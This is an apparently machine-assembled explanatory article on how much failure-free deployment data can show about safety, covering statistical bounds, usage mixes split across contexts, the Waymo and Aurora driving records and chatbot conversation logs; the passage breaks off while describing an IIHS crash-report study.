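# How much deployment data can demonstrate safety when use is split across many contexts

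## What a record without failures can show

An operating record is a history of how much people used a system, under what conditions, and what went wrong. Engineers and regulators treat such records as one kind of evidence that a system is safe, alongside design analysis and tests before release. Much of the statistical theory comes from work on the software that shuts down nuclear reactors. Driverless cars now supply the richest data, and developers of language models can make a similar argument from millions of conversations. A dangerous system would probably have failed by now, so a long record without failures is evidence that the system is not dangerous. This inference is sound, but it is hard to determine how strong the evidence is and which future uses it applies to.

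Aurora (2026), a US company that builds self-driving systems for freight trucks, made a typical claim in its second-quarter results, citing a "strong safety record" of hundreds of thousands of driverless miles with no collision attributed to its system. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) puts the total at 440,000 miles as of June. Even if both figures are accurate, one can still ask whether they show that the trucks are safer than human drivers, that they are safe in fog, or that they will stay safe on routes they have not driven yet.

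### From a clean record to a bound

Exposure is the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred. For a truck the natural unit is the mile, and for a chatbot perhaps the conversation. A reactor's protection system sits idle until something goes wrong, so engineers count demands, the times it has to act. The failure rate is the long-run number of failures per unit of exposure. It can't be observed directly, only estimated from the record, which is a sample. Someone also has to define beforehand what counts as a failure. Aurora's figure of zero covers only collisions attributed to its own system, so a car running into the back of one of its trucks presumably wouldn't count.

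Suppose each demand fails with probability q, independently of the others. The chance of getting through N demands without a failure is then (1 − q)^N. For continuous exposure, cut the total E into a very large number of thin slices, each with its own tiny chance of failure, and the same product becomes

P(no failure) = exp(−rE)

where r is the failure rate. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record. Now look for the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance. Setting exp(−rE) = 0.05 gives

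r = ln(20)/E ≈ 3/E

This is the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate compatible with the record at that confidence. Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes ln(100), or about 4.6. According to a table in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015), a claim of less than one failure in 10,000 demands requires 30,000 failure-free demands at 95% confidence and 46,000 at 99%.

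*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the standard worked case in the nuclear literature. If a system handles 4,602 demands without failing, that supports a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence, because 0.999 multiplied by itself 4,602 times is about 0.01. Sizewell B, a British reactor licensed in the 1990s, originally required its software-based protection system to have a failure probability no worse than 1 in 10,000, and the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant's safety case then showed that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. Engineers later ran about 5,000 simulated demands, which is enough for the weaker claim. The stronger claim would have needed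 roughly ten times as many, because the bound shrinks only in proportion to the number of demands.

A 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time (1% at 99% confidence). To conclude that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, an assessor must also state a prior, which is a probability distribution representing what they believed about the failure rate before seeing the record. Bishop and colleagues state their result as a probability. With a flat prior, which treats every failure probability as equally likely beforehand, the two interpretations give almost the same number, but with other priors they can differ considerably.

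For Aurora, the bound is 3/440,000, or just under 7 attributed collisions per million miles. Whether that is good depends on the benchmark rate, which is the failure rate an assessor judges the system against. For vehicles, the benchmark is usually the rate for human drivers on the same roads.

### How many miles would be enough

The best-known attempt to put numbers on this question for cars is a 2016 study from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, took their benchmarks from US traffic in 2013: 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. At that crash rate, ordinary drivers covering 440,000 miles would have 0.84 crashes on average, and a 43% chance of having none at all. For deaths the chance of none would be 99.5%. So a clean record of Aurora's length is roughly what average human drivers would produce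 almost half the time, and where deaths are concerned it carries practically no information. (The comparison is crude. The national figures cover every kind of road and vehicle, and every reported crash regardless of who caused it.)

Kalra and Paddock first applied the zero-failure bound to driverless cars. To show with 95% confidence that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is ln(20)/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

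That figure is a minimum, because driving that far without a death takes luck as well as safety. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. A fleet twice as safe has a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe would still have a death about a quarter of the time. The study therefore also covers the case where some failures occur.

The relative error in a count of rare events is about 1 over the square root of the count, so estimating the death rate to within 20% at 95% confidence takes (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths. At the human rate, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that count. Showing that the cars are safer than people takes a different number of miles, which grows steeply as the difference in safety shrinks. If the cars are 20% safer, about 5 billion miles would give an even chance of showing it at 95% confidence,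 and 11 billion would give an 80% chance. If they are 5% safer, an 80% chance requires 215 billion miles, which the same 100 cars would need nearly 10,000 years to drive.

For more frequent harms the numbers are far smaller:

| Miles needed | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without any failure, to bound the rate at the human level | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
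| To estimate a rate at the human level to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a 20% improvement on humans, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

In 2016, when Google's 55 test cars had covered 1.3 million miles, Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale, and would need simulation, scenario tests, pilot schemes and rules that adapt as evidence arrives. Robotaxi fleets have since grown well past the 100 cars assumed in the calculation, which makes the mileages in the injury and crash columns feasible. The calculation itself has not changed, and if anything it makes the record look more conclusive than it is, because it treats the human benchmark as a known constant. One year's deaths give only an estimate of the underlying rate. Many crashes go unreported,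 and correcting for that could raise the human crash rate from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles. The benchmark also changes over time, with the US death rate falling from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

An exchange on a system-safety mailing list soon after the study appeared brought out a further condition. The reliability researcher Peter Bishop read one of the study's graphs as meaning that 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each would be enough to settle the question for crashes. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that the cars would have to drive "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers.

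### The conditions behind the formula

IEC 61508, the main international standard for the safety of electronic and programmable control systems, makes that condition explicit, along with several others. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, list what the standard assumes when engineers test a system that acts on demand:

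1. The tests have the same distribution as the demands in real operation.
2. The runs are independent of one another with respect to the cause of a failure.
3. An adequate mechanism detects any failure that occurs.
4. There are more than 100 tests.
5. None of them fails.

A reactor protection system can come close to meeting all five. Cars and chatbots have more trouble.

The hardest condition to meet is that the record match real use. A context is one combination of task, user group and setting, and the usage mix, which reliability engineers call the operational profile, is the share of use that falls in each context. A car's record has to contain night driving, rain, motorways and school runs in the same proportions as future use, and a chatbot's has to contain the same mix of languages, subjects, ages and connected tools. Small differences can matter. Ladkin and Littlewood describe critical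 software that stops doing its critical job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The supplier leaves that mode out of its operating record as irrelevant to normal use. If a new customer's plant occasionally produces that combination, the software will occasionally fail, however well everything else matches. A phrase that gets a chatbot past its safety training would be a similar case, because it would not appear in the record until somebody found it and posted it online.

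Sometimes nobody thought to log the relevant condition. In another of their examples, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended.

Independence holds for the reactor software because operators normally reset it after each shutdown, so every run starts from the same state. If ten cars of one make cross the same flooded junction in an evening, the crossings are closer to one test than to ten. The same is true when ten thousand students paste the same homework question into a chatbot. Ladkin and Littlewood add that the failure rate must stay constant over time. A software update to a car or a new version of a language model may change that rate. Aurora, for example, cited a clean record for the same quarter in which it launched its second-generation hardware on a new truck.

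Failures are easy to notice in simulated emergencies at a reactor, because each simulation should end in a shutdown. A car crash is also hard to overlook, though a near miss may leave no trace. Bad medical advice from a chatbot can cause harm days later that no log records.

Applying the minimum of 100 tests requires deciding what counts as one test. It might be a mile, a trip or a junction for a vehicle, or a message, a conversation or a user's whole history with the system for a chatbot. The minimum looks small next to the total use of a large fleet or chatbot, but a narrow context, such as a rare language combined with a specialist task, may have fewer than 100 tests on record.

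The 3 in the formula is correct only when there have been no failures. One failure raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/E, and two raise it to 6.3/E. In the nuclear setting, engineers fix the software after a failure and restart the tests from zero. A car company can fix its software too, but restarting the count means discarding the miles already driven. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will fail somewhere every day under almost any broad definition of failure, so a claim of zero failures usually depends on a narrow definition.

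Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their paper because assessors they knew reported that many developers skip all this and just put numbers into the formula. Their example is a client with about 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system, far more than the formula requires for the safety level the client wants. They object that the formula holds only if future inputs have the same distribution as past ones, and they even say that exactly the same inputs would have to recur. That last requirement is too strict, because the inputs can differ as long as they come from the same distribution. But their main complaint stands, since the client has a count of hours and no account of what happened in them. The guidance that invites the mistake, Annex D of the standard's seventh part, had not changed since 1997 when Ladkin (2016) criticised it in a talk, *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical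 Software*. A third edition with a revised Annex D is now close, with voting having ended on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026).

### Three kinds of claim

Even when a record meets every condition, people use it to support claims of quite different strength.

An average claim is about the failure rate across all use, assuming the mix of uses stays the same. For example, the zero-failure bound directly supports the average claim that Aurora's trucks, on the same routes in the same weather, will have fewer than 7 attributed collisions per million miles.

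A per-context claim is that the failure rate is acceptable in a named context or in every context. "This chatbot responds safely to teenagers who mention self-harm" is an example. Ten million conversations without a known failure may include only a few thousand with such teenagers, and only those are direct evidence for the claim.

A changed-mix claim concerns the failure rate after the usage mix has changed. In its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026), Aurora reported that its system had passed 250,000 driverless miles in January. It also announced seven additional routes and driverless operation in rain, fog and heavy wind, and noted its "perfect driverless safety record". Anyone who takes that record as evidence about driving on the new routes or in fog is making a changed-mix claim.

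A numerical example from Bishop and Povyakalo shows how much the three can differ. A protection system passes 3,000 tests without failing. The tests cover five classes of demand in the proportions expected in service, and one rare class accounts for only 6 of them, or 0.2%. For the average claim, the 95% upper bound is about 1 failure in 1,000 demands. For the rare class alone, six tests without failure are compatible with a failure probability of up to 39%. This adds little to the average while the class stays rare, because 39% of 0.2% is less than 1 in 1,000. If the class grows to 10.2% of demands and the most common class shrinks by the same amount, the upper bound for the same software, based on the same tests, rises to about 40 failures in 1,000 demands.

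## How splitting a record by context weakens it

The rare class in that example was a problem because only 6 of the 3,000 tests fell into it. Dividing any record by context likewise leaves less data for each part. Suppose a system has run for E units of exposure without a failure, spread evenly over K contexts. The upper bound on its overall failure rate is 3/E. Each context has only E/K units, so its bound is 3K/E, which is K times looser. With 20 equal contexts, a record that supports an overall bound of 1 failure in 100,000 supports a bound of only 1 in 5,000 for each context.

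Whether that loss matters depends on what the data is used for. Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, written for suppliers of the European Space Agency, consider a control system used in many different plants. The average failure rate is enough for an owner who knows the cost of each failure and wants to predict the yearly loss. But Strigini and Littlewood call the average "useless" for a regulator who has to license each dangerous plant separately. They also warn that tests built around an average user may not represent any real user, since people can have quite different experiences of the same software. A chatbot company can use the average to predict how many harmful conversations to expect in a year, but it needs a separate figure for thirteen-year-olds asking about medicines to decide whether the product is fit for them.

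### One verdict or twenty

Twenty bounds, each at 95% confidence, look like twenty chances to be wrong. But if no failure has occurred in any context, all twenty hold together at 95% with no adjustment. The reason comes out of the analysis by Bishop and Povyakalo. Write n_i for the exposure in context i and r_i for its failure rate. The chance of a clean record in every context is then roughly

exp(−(n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + … + n_K r_K))

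An assessor working at 95% confidence keeps every combination of rates for which this chance is at least 5%, which means every combination with

n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + … + n_K r_K ≤ ln(20) ≈ 3

The left-hand side is the expected number of failures in the whole record, so a clean record is compatible with up to three expected failures in total. A context's failure rate is highest when all three belong to it and every other context has a failure rate of zero. Its rate is then 3/n_i, so 3/n_i is a valid bound for each context. All the bounds hold at once, although no two contexts can be at their limits together.

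Berger (1980) proved the general result in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, for buyers deciding whether to accept a product that must meet several standards. His example is upholstery fabric, which has nine requirements for properties such as strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. A buyer who tests each requirement at a 5% risk of error, and accepts the fabric only if it passes all nine tests, runs at most a 5% risk of accepting bad fabric. This is because bad fabric misses at least one requirement, and it passes the test for that requirement at most 5% of the time.

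The position changes if the assessor gives each context its own verdict, for example by approving a chatbot for the contexts with clean records and withholding it from the rest. Suppose the true rate in all 20 contexts is just above the acceptable limit. Each still has nearly a 5% chance of a clean record, so the chance of wrongly approving at least one is about 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To bring this back to 5%, the assessor can divide the permitted error by the number of contexts, which statisticians call the Bonferroni correction. The bound for a clean context becomes

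ln(K/0.05)/n_i

For K = 20, the numerator is ln(400), or about 6. Each context has a twentieth of the exposure, so the bound is about 120/E. This is 40 times looser than the overall bound, compared with 20 times looser when the assessor requires a clean record in every context. Most of the loss still comes from dividing the data, because the correction grows only with the logarithm of K. With 1,000 equal contexts, dividing the data loosens the bound by a factor of 1,000, and the correction loosens it by a further factor of 3.3.

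Someone who cares about a single context, and names it before looking at the record, doesn't need to correct for the number of contexts. They do need the correction if they pick the context afterwards because its record is clean.

Requiring a record with no failures in every context gives tighter bounds, but even very good systems will rarely meet that requirement. Suppose a system is ten times safer than the limit in each of 20 contexts, and each context has just enough exposure for a record with no failures to meet the limit. The system would average 0.3 failures per context and 6 in total, so the chance of no failures in any context is e⁻⁶, or about 1 in 400. If each context had twice the exposure and were judged separately, the same system would be approved in about 11 of the 20 on average.

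### A thousand contexts

A deployed language model has far more than 20 contexts, and some get much more use than others. A chatbot could have a record of 30 million conversations with no failures, if failure is defined narrowly, for example as advice that leads to serious injury. Dividing its use into 20 tasks, 10 user groups and 5 settings gives 1,000 contexts. If use is proportional to 1/rank, the tenth most common context gets a tenth as much use as the most common one. The most common context then has 13.4% of all conversations, or about 4 million, and the rarest has about 4,000.

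| Context | Conversations | Upper bound per million conversations | The same, with a separate verdict for each context |
|---|---|---|---|
| All use together | 30 million | 0.1 | |
| Busiest | 4.0 million | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| 10th busiest | 401,000 | 7.5 | 25 |
| 100th busiest | 40,100 | 75 | 250 |
| Rarest | 4,010 | 750 | 2,500 |

The bound for the rarest context is about 7,500 times looser than the overall one. To claim at most 1 failure in 100,000 conversations in every context, the company would need 300,000 conversations in each. Only the 13 busiest contexts have that many, and together they account for 42% of use. If the usage mix stayed the same, the whole record would have to grow to about 2.2 billion conversations for the rarest context to reach 300,000.

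The 1/rank assumption probably makes the rare contexts look better covered than they are. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) ranks 35,014 occupational tasks by their share of prompts to Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. The top 100 tasks make up just over 50% of prompts and the top 500 just under 80%. A 1/rank curve over the same number of tasks would put 47% of use in the top 100 but only 62% in the top 500, leaving almost twice as much for the rest. If 30 million conversations followed the real distribution, the remaining 34,514 tasks would average about 175 each, which gives an upper bound of 1.7%. Dividing each task's conversations by user group or setting would raise that bound further.

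All these figures depend on treating each conversation as an independent trial, which is riskier in a small context than in a large one. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that read official hazard statements off web pages about chemicals. It divided the task into two contexts, substances with a single hazard statement and substances with several. The test covered only nine substances, two in one context and seven in the other, and each of three models read each page ten times.

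One of the models, GPT-5-mini, never failed. It had 20 clean runs in the single-statement context, which would put an upper bound of 14% on its failure rate if the runs were independent. But the runs covered only two substances. If ten readings of the same page count as one trial, the model had two trials and the bound is 78%. Tunctürk and colleagues put the whole experiment's effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative, between 9 and 267. A large chatbot has the same problem wherever a few heavy users, or one company's automated requests, supply most of the conversations in a rare context.

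### What an average hides

An average claim can be true while one context has a failure rate nobody would accept. Let a context have 0.1% of use and fail 100 times as often as the usual rate r. The average is then

0.999r + 0.001 × 100r ≈ 1.1r

which is a rise of only about 10%. In the 1,000-context example, the 134th busiest context has about that share of use, or 30,000 conversations.

Someone who watches only the total has to tell a 10% excess from ordinary fluctuation. To have an 80% chance of noticing the excess, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, they need a record long enough to contain about 650 failures at the usual rate. If that rate is 1 in a million, that means about 650 million conversations. The calculation also assumes that they know the usual rate, which they have no obvious way to find from the total alone.

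Looking inside the context takes far less data. The failure rate there is 1 in 10,000, so about 16,000 conversations give an 80% chance of at least one failure, while an ordinary context of that size would show one only 1.6% of the time. The chatbot collects those 16,000 conversations after 16 million overall, a fortieth of the 650 million needed when looking only at the total. If nobody knows where to look, an analyst has to scan all 1,000 contexts, and some ordinary ones will contain a failure by chance. After correcting for 1,000 tests, this context needs three failures to stand out. An 80% chance of seeing three requires about 43,000 conversations there and 43 million overall, still far fewer than 650 million.

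Small test campaigns can miss a context in which the software often fails. Strigini and Littlewood imagine a class that accounts for 1% of use and in which the software fails one time in ten. A campaign of 1,000 tests in proportion to use puts 10 tests in that class, and 35% of such campaigns would produce no failures there. If the tester devotes 100 of the 1,000 tests to the class, about 10 failures are likely. But the tester has to suspect the class beforehand, and Strigini and Littlewood caution that commonly accepted hunches about where software fails have often been wrong.

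### When the usage mix changes

The mix of uses changes, sometimes within days. In a March report, Anthropic (2026) found that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of use on Claude.ai between November 2025 and February 2026, partly because students in some countries were on winter break. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% over the same period. In a June report, Anthropic (2026) found that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

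Bishop and Povyakalo worked out what a clean record can still support after such a change, provided the failure rate within each context stays the same. Let p_i be the share of future use that falls in context i. The future failure rate is then

p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + p_K r_K

and the record still allows at most three expected failures in total. To find the upper bound, one has to distribute those three among the contexts in the way that makes the future failure rate as high as possible. Each expected failure assigned to context i raises that context's rate by 1/n_i, and so raises the future rate by p_i/n_i. The worst case is to assign all three to the context where p_i/n_i is largest, which is the one with the most future use relative to its past exposure. This gives

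upper bound = ln(1/α) × the largest p_i/n_i

where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence, so that ln(1/α) is about 3.

The average claim is the special case where the future mix is the same as the past one, so p_i/n_i equals 1/E in every context and the result is 3/E. The per-context claim is the special case where all future use falls in context i, so p_i is 1 and the result is 3/n_i.

The formula is slightly too cautious. The exact bound has no simple expression, so Bishop and Povyakalo replaced (1 − r)^n with exp(−rn), which is never smaller and therefore allows a few more combinations of rates. This makes little difference unless the decisive context has very few tests, as it does in their example. Six tests without a failure limit the rare class's failure probability to 39%, but the formula allows 3/6, or 50%. When the rare class's share of demands grows 51-fold, the formula therefore gives a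 bound of 51 failures in 1,000 demands instead of the exact 40.

Bishop and Povyakalo also interpret the result as a count of relevant tests. Under the new mix, the 3,000 tests count as only about 59 (3,000/51), because matching the new proportions means keeping all 6 tests of the rare class and setting aside most of the others.

In the chatbot example, suppose a large hospital group adopts the product and the rarest context grows from 0.013% of use to 1%. The overall bound rises 75-fold, from 1 in 10 million to 7.5 in a million, though 99% of use is still in other contexts. If the record came from ordinary days, an eightfold surge in tax questions could raise the bound eightfold on the day it happens. The shift in personal use from 35% to 42% would raise it by only a fifth. A narrow category can raise the bound more than a broad one because its share of use can easily grow many times over.

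It is tempting to spread the three expected failures over the contexts instead of assigning them all to the worst one. A formula that Ehrenberger published in 2013 amounts to dividing them in proportion to future use, and it gives about 6 failures in 1,000 for the example above, against a true bound of 40. (Bishop and Povyakalo print an even lower figure of about 2, apparently because they left out the factor of 3.)

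A smaller increase is defensible if one assumes more about where the faults are. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) divides a program into blocks of code and assumes that every line is equally likely to contain a fault. In one example, an opening block is followed by two branches of equal length. Testers send 99% of runs down one branch, and users later divide evenly between the two. Bishop's bound rises 17-fold. The formula from the later work would give a 50-fold rise, because it allows for all the risk being in the less-tested branch. If the testers had also divided their runs evenly, Bishop's bound would not have risen at all, however users divided theirs. But this depends on faults being spread evenly through the code, and language models have no obvious equivalent of lines of code.

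Bishop and Povyakalo propose running extra tests in the rare classes. Protecting the bound against a class gaining a further share Δp of use requires adding Δp times the original number of tests to that class. In their example Δp is 10%, so the rare class gets 300 more tests. With 306 tests in the class, the shift from 0.2% to 10.2% no longer raises the bound. If some other class grew by ten percentage points instead, the bound could still rise, but by a factor of 2.3 at most. Adding 300 tests to each of the five classes increases the original campaign by half and keeps the original bound for any shift of that size.

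Protecting against small shifts in the mix of use takes far fewer tests. Giving each of 50 very rare classes at least five tests adds at most 250 tests to a campaign of 4,600. This protection holds only while each of those classes stays below about 0.1% of demands. But an assessor who knows nothing about the future mix has to allow for all use falling in any one class, and so needs the full number of tests, 3 divided by the target rate, in every class.

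For the chatbot whose rarest context grows to 1% of use, the original bound requires 300,000 clean conversations in that context instead of 4,000. The extra 296,000 are only 1% of the whole record, but they are hard to collect. A nuclear engineer can run a few hundred more simulated demands, whereas a chatbot company can't order hundreds of thousands of real conversations from people who rarely use its product. It has to write or generate them, then show that they resemble what those people would have said. It also can't add tests for a context that nobody has thought of yet.

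### Where to draw the lines

The calculations so far take the list of contexts as given, but someone has to choose it. The changed-mix bound assumes that each context keeps the same failure rate, which may not hold for a broad context. If "medical questions" is a single context, its internal mix could shift from colds to chemotherapy doses without changing the formula's result. Splitting the context addresses this but leaves less data in each part. Ten extra yes-or-no distinctions, such as whether the user is an adult or whether the chatbot can search the web, would turn the 1,000 contexts into about a million. The 30 million conversations would then average 29 per context, and the typical upper bound on a context's failure rate would be about 10%.

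Merging contexts can make a high failure rate in one of them harder to notice. If a context with 100 times the usual failure rate is merged with ordinary ones that have nine times as much use, the combined rate is only about 11 times the usual one. It makes sense to split contexts where there is a reason to expect different failure rates. Strigini and Littlewood describe a control program that behaves differently inside a narrow range of temperatures, which occurs 1% of the time. That range should be assessed separately even before anyone knows whether the program is better or worse there. An assessor who can justify the claim that two contexts with equal amounts of use share a failure rate may merge them and halve the bound on that rate. Partial pooling is a compromise between splitting and merging that estimates each context's failure rate partly from the others.

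People also have to be able to tell from a log which context each use belongs to. Tunctürk and colleagues grouped their substances by the number of hazard statements in the official record, which is the answer the models were supposed to produce. They point out that nobody could sort live requests that way, and suggest using a stand-in such as molecular size. A chatbot company that wants a separate record for minors has a similar problem, because it often doesn't know its users' ages.

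The list of contexts should be settled before anyone looks at the failures. Otherwise, a developer can merge a context with a high failure rate into a large, safe one, and a critic can define a context so narrowly that it contains only a single bad conversation and has a failure rate of 100%.

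## The case that a large enough record demonstrates safety

Splitting a deployment record by context loosens every bound on the failure rate, but each part can still become informative if the record keeps growing. The clearest example is Waymo, which offers driverless rides in more than ten US cities. In September 2026, Waymo called the data from its first 270 million driverless miles "unequivocal".

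For self-driving cars, the argument is roughly that deaths are too rare to compare, but injuries and airbag deployments are common enough to give a precise rate. Proponents would compare that rate with the rate for human drivers on the same streets, not with a national average. They would also publish the margins of error and keep the cars driving, because each extra mile narrows those margins.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) argued that 6.1 million miles, all driven with trained operators on board, were already enough to detect moderate-to-large differences in the rate of minor collisions. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 161 million miles was for showing a 20% reduction in injuries, and showing a larger reduction takes far fewer miles. If the cars in fact cause 80% fewer injuries, about 8 million miles would give a better than 80% chance of showing that they are safer than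 human drivers.

### Matching the benchmark to the same streets

Comparing crash rates requires crash counts and mileage for both Waymo and human drivers. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Its crash counts come from reports that the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has required from operators of automated vehicles since 2021. For human drivers, Waymo uses police crash records and state mileage estimates from the counties where it operates, including only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways.

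Waymo's crash rate and the human benchmark have to use the same unit. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100. Waymo counts crashes per mile driven by its own vehicles, so the benchmark has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Nationally there are 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so using the first figure would understate the human crash rate by over 40%.

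NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises its injury benchmark to account for them. Without that correction, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those comparisons probably understate its cars' safety slightly.

The last adjustment is for location. Crash rates are higher in dense districts, and a taxi fleet goes where its passengers want to go. Waymo therefore divides each city into small areas and calculates

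benchmark = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_n h_n

where h_i is the human crash rate in area i and w_i is the share of Waymo's miles driven there. In effect, this gives human drivers the robotaxis' usage mix. The benchmark then moves with the service. Between December 2025 and June 2026, Waymo's total in the San Francisco area rose from 54 to 82 million miles, while the human injury benchmark fell from 7.5 to 6.7 crashes per million miles, presumably because the service spread into quieter places.

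Human crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust the benchmark for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

### The record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. It counts every crash in which its moving car made contact with anything or anyone, regardless of fault, and includes injuries to people outside the car. Waymo shows its 95% intervals as error bars. The intervals below are calculated from its counts using the same kind of method, treating the human benchmark as exact.

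| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

This is strong evidence for the claim about average safety. The serious-injury count may still rise, because Waymo uses police reports to classify those crashes and marks a case as unknown until it gets the report. But even if the count doubled to six, the reduction would be about 90%.

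The cities differ more than the total suggests:

| City | Miles (millions) | Injury crashes, Waymo / expected | Reduction (95% interval) | Serious crashes, Waymo / expected | Highest serious-crash rate compatible with the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 52 / 180 | 71% (62–78%) | 1 / 9.5 | 0.6 × human |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 55 / 553 | 90% (87–93%) | 2 / 33 | 0.2 × human |
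| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 58 / 167 | 65% (55–74%) | 0 / 10 | 0.4 × human |
| Austin | 21.1 | 11 / 68 | 84% (71–92%) | 0 / 3.6 | 1.0 × human |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 7 / 56 | 87% (74–95%) | 0 / 1.9 | 1.9 × human |

(The last column uses the upper end of a two-sided interval, which for a clean record allows 3.7 expected crashes instead of 3.)

San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but over half of the expected injuries, so it has the most influence on the overall figure. Without it, the reduction is still large, at 73%, and this is probably a better guide to what would happen if Waymo grew mainly in cities like Phoenix and Los Angeles.

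Waymo's record in Atlanta became informative as its mileage grew. At the end of 2025, Waymo left the city out of its analysis because it had too few miles there. By March 2026 it had 5.4 million, and Waymo (2026) reported significant reductions in injury and airbag crashes. Its cars had 5 injury crashes, compared with about 35 expected for human drivers over the same distance, and 1 airbag crash, compared with 16 expected. They had no serious-injury crashes, but human drivers would be expected to have only 1.2, and would have none about 30% of the time.

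One city's record can therefore be enough to answer one safety question but not another. At Atlanta's human crash rates, a record with no crashes of a given type becomes statistically significant after about 600,000 miles for injuries, 1.2 million for airbag deployments and 17 million for serious injuries. Atlanta's injury result still holds comfortably after adjusting for testing five cities separately, which raises the upper limit from 26% to 31% of the human rate.

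Atlanta's clean record on serious injuries may already have ended. In October 2026 a speeding car hit an SUV, then ran into a Waymo that had stopped to avoid it. Two passengers in the speeding car alleged serious injuries, according to the federal report in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. If police records confirm the injuries, Atlanta will need about 25 million miles, instead of 17 million, before its serious-injury record is informative. Los Angeles, which also had a clean record through June, had a similar case in September, when an SUV crossed three lanes and hit a Waymo head-on, according to The Machine Record. Los Angeles has 67 million miles, so even with one such crash its serious-injury rate would be well below the human rate.

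### Which crashes have become rarer

A lower average crash rate could hide a type of crash that robotaxis have more often than human drivers do. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* by sorting the crashes from the first 56.7 million miles into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

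The June 2026 figures show the same pattern. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers. It had 7 injury crashes involving pedestrians, compared with an expected 93 (a reduction of 84–97% at 95% confidence), and 9 involving cyclists, compared with 65 (74–94%). The reduction in front-to-rear injury crashes was much smaller, from an expected 169 to 88 (36–58%), and these now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of those expected for human drivers.

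Other drivers seem to cause many of the crashes that remain. For Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a reporter read the accounts of 78 Waymo crashes with an injury or airbag deployment between August 2025 and March 2026, and was struck by how many involved serious mistakes by somebody else. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across every company that files federal reports. The comparison doesn't use mileage, so it can't give crash rates, but its results match Waymo's figures in showing that intersection and single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars.

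This breakdown is useful, but it separates crashes by type without separating miles by driving conditions. Every crash type has the same denominator, all 271.3 million miles. To find the failure rate in fog or on unlit roads, an analyst would need to know how many miles Waymo and human drivers each covered in those conditions.

### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, made its own comparison in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used the federal crash reports for July 2021 to December 2024. To handle the reporting problem, they removed the robotaxi crashes that people wouldn't normally report, whereas Waymo estimated how many crashes human drivers fail to report.

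The researchers started with 1,692 records. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and removing those that weren't real crashes, weren't on public roads or didn't involve the automation left 736. They then read each account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police, disregarding the vehicle's expensive sensors and company branding. They answered yes or maybe for 159. Of these, 89 involved Waymo vehicles, 64 of them in driverless operation.

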